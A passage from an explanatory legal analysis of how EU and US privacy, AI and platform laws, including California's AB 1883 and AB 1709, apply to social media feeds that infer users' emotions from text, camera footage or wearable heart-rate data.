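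The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, and software that measures a smile doesn't do that. The camera feed's face readings could therefore trigger the AI Act's notice duty without triggering the GDPR's stricter rules, unless they revealed something about health. The GDPR's preamble, however, counts information about a person's physiological state as health data whatever its source, so a platform running the wearable feed would almost certainly need the widower's explicit consent to use his heart rate.

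In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that a social network may not target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data. The case was about advertising, but a platform that wanted a baseline of someone's moods spanning several years would have to explain why it needed one that long.

The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

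### Advertising, children and switching personalisation off

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans platforms from using special category data to profile people for advertising, even with their consent. If the widower's mood estimate counts as health data, a platform can't use it to target him with advertisements for sessions with a psychic, but if it is only an estimate of sadness, this ban doesn't apply. Platforms also can't profile users for advertising when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor, which would prevent much of what Wynn-Williams says Meta did to teenagers. Neither ban covers how platforms order ordinary posts.

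The Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main factors that determine what people see in their feeds, and why some matter more than others. A platform that relied heavily on estimated mood to rank posts would have to disclose this, whatever data the estimate came from. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess serious risks to people's mental well-being and offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling.

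The right to an unprofiled feed is the most useful rule for someone who doesn't want a feed to respond to their mood. An unprofiled feed can't draw on a person's camera footage or comments, whether or not the platform labels a pattern in them as grief. The option has to be usable, though. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier to find and to stop the apps from switching people back. Meta said it would appeal.

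Australia has planned something similar under the name "my feed, my way". eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report from September, describes proposed legislation that would make social media companies let users opt out of the algorithm and return to posts from friends, family and pages they follow. Australians did not yet have this right at the time of the report.

Few people may use such a switch. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, which the Australian communication lecturer Lisa Harrison described to eNCA, only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations. The rest may still object to a platform estimating their moods. The switch removes all personalisation at once, so someone who likes the recipe recommendations but dislikes the emotional profiling has to accept both or give up both.

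### How American law treats the three feeds

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers doctors, insurers and companies that work for them, but usually not a social network that gets heart-rate data from a customer's watch. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it ordered the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing clients' health information with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. A platform that used mood estimates for advertising would run a much greater risk of similar action if it had promised not to than if it had promised nothing.

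State laws provide some protection. Illinois requires written notice and consent before a company collects a scan of face geometry, a voiceprint or certain other biometric identifiers. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the state's supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. The law doesn't cover a feed that infers emotions from text, and its list of biometric identifiers doesn't include heart rate.

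Even the camera-based feed may fall outside the Illinois law. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers a face scan only if it can identify someone. Software that maps the widower's whole face would probably qualify, but software that measures only the corners of his mouth might not. The law was written to protect identity, so it may not protect private emotions when the software can't identify the person.

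Washington state's My Health My Data Act is broader. It covers information linked to a person that identifies their physical or mental health status, including vital signs and bodily measurements, so it applies to the wearable feed. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data. The state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that assigns customers a pregnancy score based on their purchases, which is similar to Nissenbaum's vitamins example. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for something the customer has requested. The law would cover the text feed if the feed's estimate amounted to a statement about mental health, but the boundary between that and ordinary sadness is as unclear in Washington as in Europe.

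California's consumer privacy law covers all three feeds but doesn't settle that question. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a company uses to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends", attitudes or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people's right to see their data includes inferences a company has made internally. If the widower lived in California, he could therefore ask to see his mood estimates, but he might not be able to have them deleted, because the right to deletion covers only information a company has collected from him. The law mostly lets adults find out how their data is used and object to some uses. It doesn't require a platform to ask before estimating a mood.

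About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and most require consent for the use of sensitive data, including data about health conditions or diagnoses. Colorado's rules explicitly extend this requirement to inferences about a mental health condition. Sadness is not a diagnosis, so the text feed could operate in most of the country without users' consent, as long as its operator didn't claim that it detects depression.

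### Two new Californian laws

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system, according to the final text on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*AB 1883*, 2026). The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. Most Californian laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, and this one sets no other date.

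AB 1883 protects the staff of schools and universities but, unlike the EU's ban, not their students. But it covers more kinds of data than the ban, including text as well as faces, because it defines surveillance tools to include any that collect employees' communications, actions or behaviour. An employer in Los Angeles can't run the text feed on its staff's messages to find out who is unhappy. Doing so in Lisbon wouldn't break the AI Act's ban, though the employer would still have to comply with the GDPR. The Californian law allows tools that "ensure safety", and courts will have to decide whether that includes inferring emotions for safety reasons.

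AB 1883 answers the common objection that lawmakers can't write a rule on emotional inference without limiting it to biometrics, though it doesn't cover what Facebook shows the widower at home. HKS Student Policy Review's *George Orwell's Dystopian World is Coming to Life* criticises the lack of any American law preventing companies from collecting emotional data and using it against people, but that is about to change for employees in California.

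The other law, AB 1709, concerns children's feeds and doesn't mention emotions. It began as a complete ban on social media for young people, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), an American advocacy group that lobbied to narrow it. The version signed on 10 September bars platforms from giving users under 16 an "addictive feed" or videos that play automatically. Common Sense Media notes that nobody in either house voted against it.

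GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) defines a feed as addictive if it selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device, subject to some exceptions. That would cover the text feed and ordinary engagement ranking. Children may still have accounts and see posts they have expressly asked for, such as those from people they follow. Parents can't consent to an exception for under-16s, although an earlier Californian law allows such feeds for minors if a parent agrees. The penalty is up to $25,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one, so a platform whose negligence affected 1,000 children could pay up to $25 million.

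One exception could allow a feed that reads users' faces through the camera. It covers information that the platform doesn't persistently associate with the user and that doesn't concern the user's earlier interactions with posts. Suppose an app read a 15-year-old's expression when it opened, chose posts to suit it and immediately deleted the reading. The app would arguably meet both conditions, as long as it used no baseline or viewing history. Legislators probably didn't intend to allow feeds based on facial expressions while banning feeds based on likes. The attorney general could close this gap by using regulations to add other features to the ban.

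AB 1709 takes effect in January 2027 unless a court blocks it. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November to stop it (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*; Patton, 2026, *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors*).

Free speech is likely to be a large part of the dispute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression, but left open the case of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A company that gives weight to improving the user's mood (L above zero in the earlier formula) is judging what people ought to read, which looks more like an editor's choice. Its feed therefore has a stronger claim to be speech than one that only follows predicted engagement, and might be harder to regulate.

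### Making emotional data a protected category

One way to close the gap for text is to protect emotional data whatever its source. Andalibi and Buss proposed this based on their interviews, and the study *Regulating Emotion AI in the United States* (2025) considers the proposal for American law. Andalibi also told the University of Michigan School of Information that the United States should regulate the technology and the data it produces. The EU's data protection authorities went further in 2021 and recommended banning the inference of emotions, with exceptions for some uses in health and research.

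If EU lawmakers added data revealing a person's emotional state to the GDPR's special categories, a platform would generally need explicit consent for all three feeds, whether or not the widower's sadness counted as a health condition. The Digital Services Act's advertising ban refers to the same list, so platforms could also no longer choose advertisements by estimated mood.

In 2024, California and Colorado created a similar category by adding neural data to their privacy laws, before most people owned a device that could collect it. But California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A category for emotional data would go further, because most of that data is inferred.

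The main objection is that a broad definition would cover a great deal of harmless software. A hotel that counts complaints in its reviews, a shop that forwards angry emails to senior staff and a program that warns a writer that a draft sounds rude all analyse emotional tone. If each needed explicit consent, people would face many more consent requests and would probably read them even less carefully. Small companies might abandon useful tools, while a large platform could afford the lawyers. AB 1883 may already have this problem, since an email program that flags an employee's angry draft could count as recognising an emotional state.

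A narrower definition would avoid most of this. The law could protect an inference about an identifiable person's emotional state when a company stores it or uses it to treat that person differently. The hotel could still count complaints, because it draws no conclusions about particular guests. The writing program could check a draft without storing the result. The widower's nightly estimate would be covered, because it is linked to his name and changes what he sees. The shop is a borderline case because it treats angry customers differently. Lawmakers might exempt a brief use that someone would expect when sending a complaint.

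Such a law would also have to allow for suicide screening. Facebook's difficulties in Ireland show that treating data as sensitive can delay a system that might save lives as well as one used for advertising. An exception for emergencies, with published results and human review, would be reasonable.

No definition of emotional data would cover the ordinary engagement ranker, because it never estimates the widower's grief. A law that protected only named emotions would also give companies a reason to stop naming them. Rules about profiling, such as the right to an unprofiled feed, would still apply. Rules on emotional data and rules on profiling would protect different people. The widower might want recommendations without a record of his moods, while P3 would probably want neither the recommendations nor the record.

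### The three feeds compared

The table shows how the main rules apply to each feed in December 2026, or will apply once they take effect.

| Rule | Text feed | Camera feed | Wearable feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: tell users (since August 2026) | No, unless it uses typing rhythm or faces in photos | Yes | Very probably |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties (from December 2027) | No, with the same exceptions | Yes | Very probably |
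| EU AI Act: manipulation ban (since February 2025) | Only if significant harm is likely | Same | Same |
| GDPR: explicit consent, in most cases | If the estimate reveals health | If the estimate reveals health | Almost certainly |
| Digital Services Act: option without profiling | Yes, on very large platforms | Same | Same |
| Illinois biometric law | No | If the scan can identify the user | No, for heart rate |
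| Washington health data law | If the estimate reveals mental health | If the estimate reveals mental health | Yes |
| California AB 1709: ban for under-16s (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, unless it keeps no data and ignores past activity | Same as camera |
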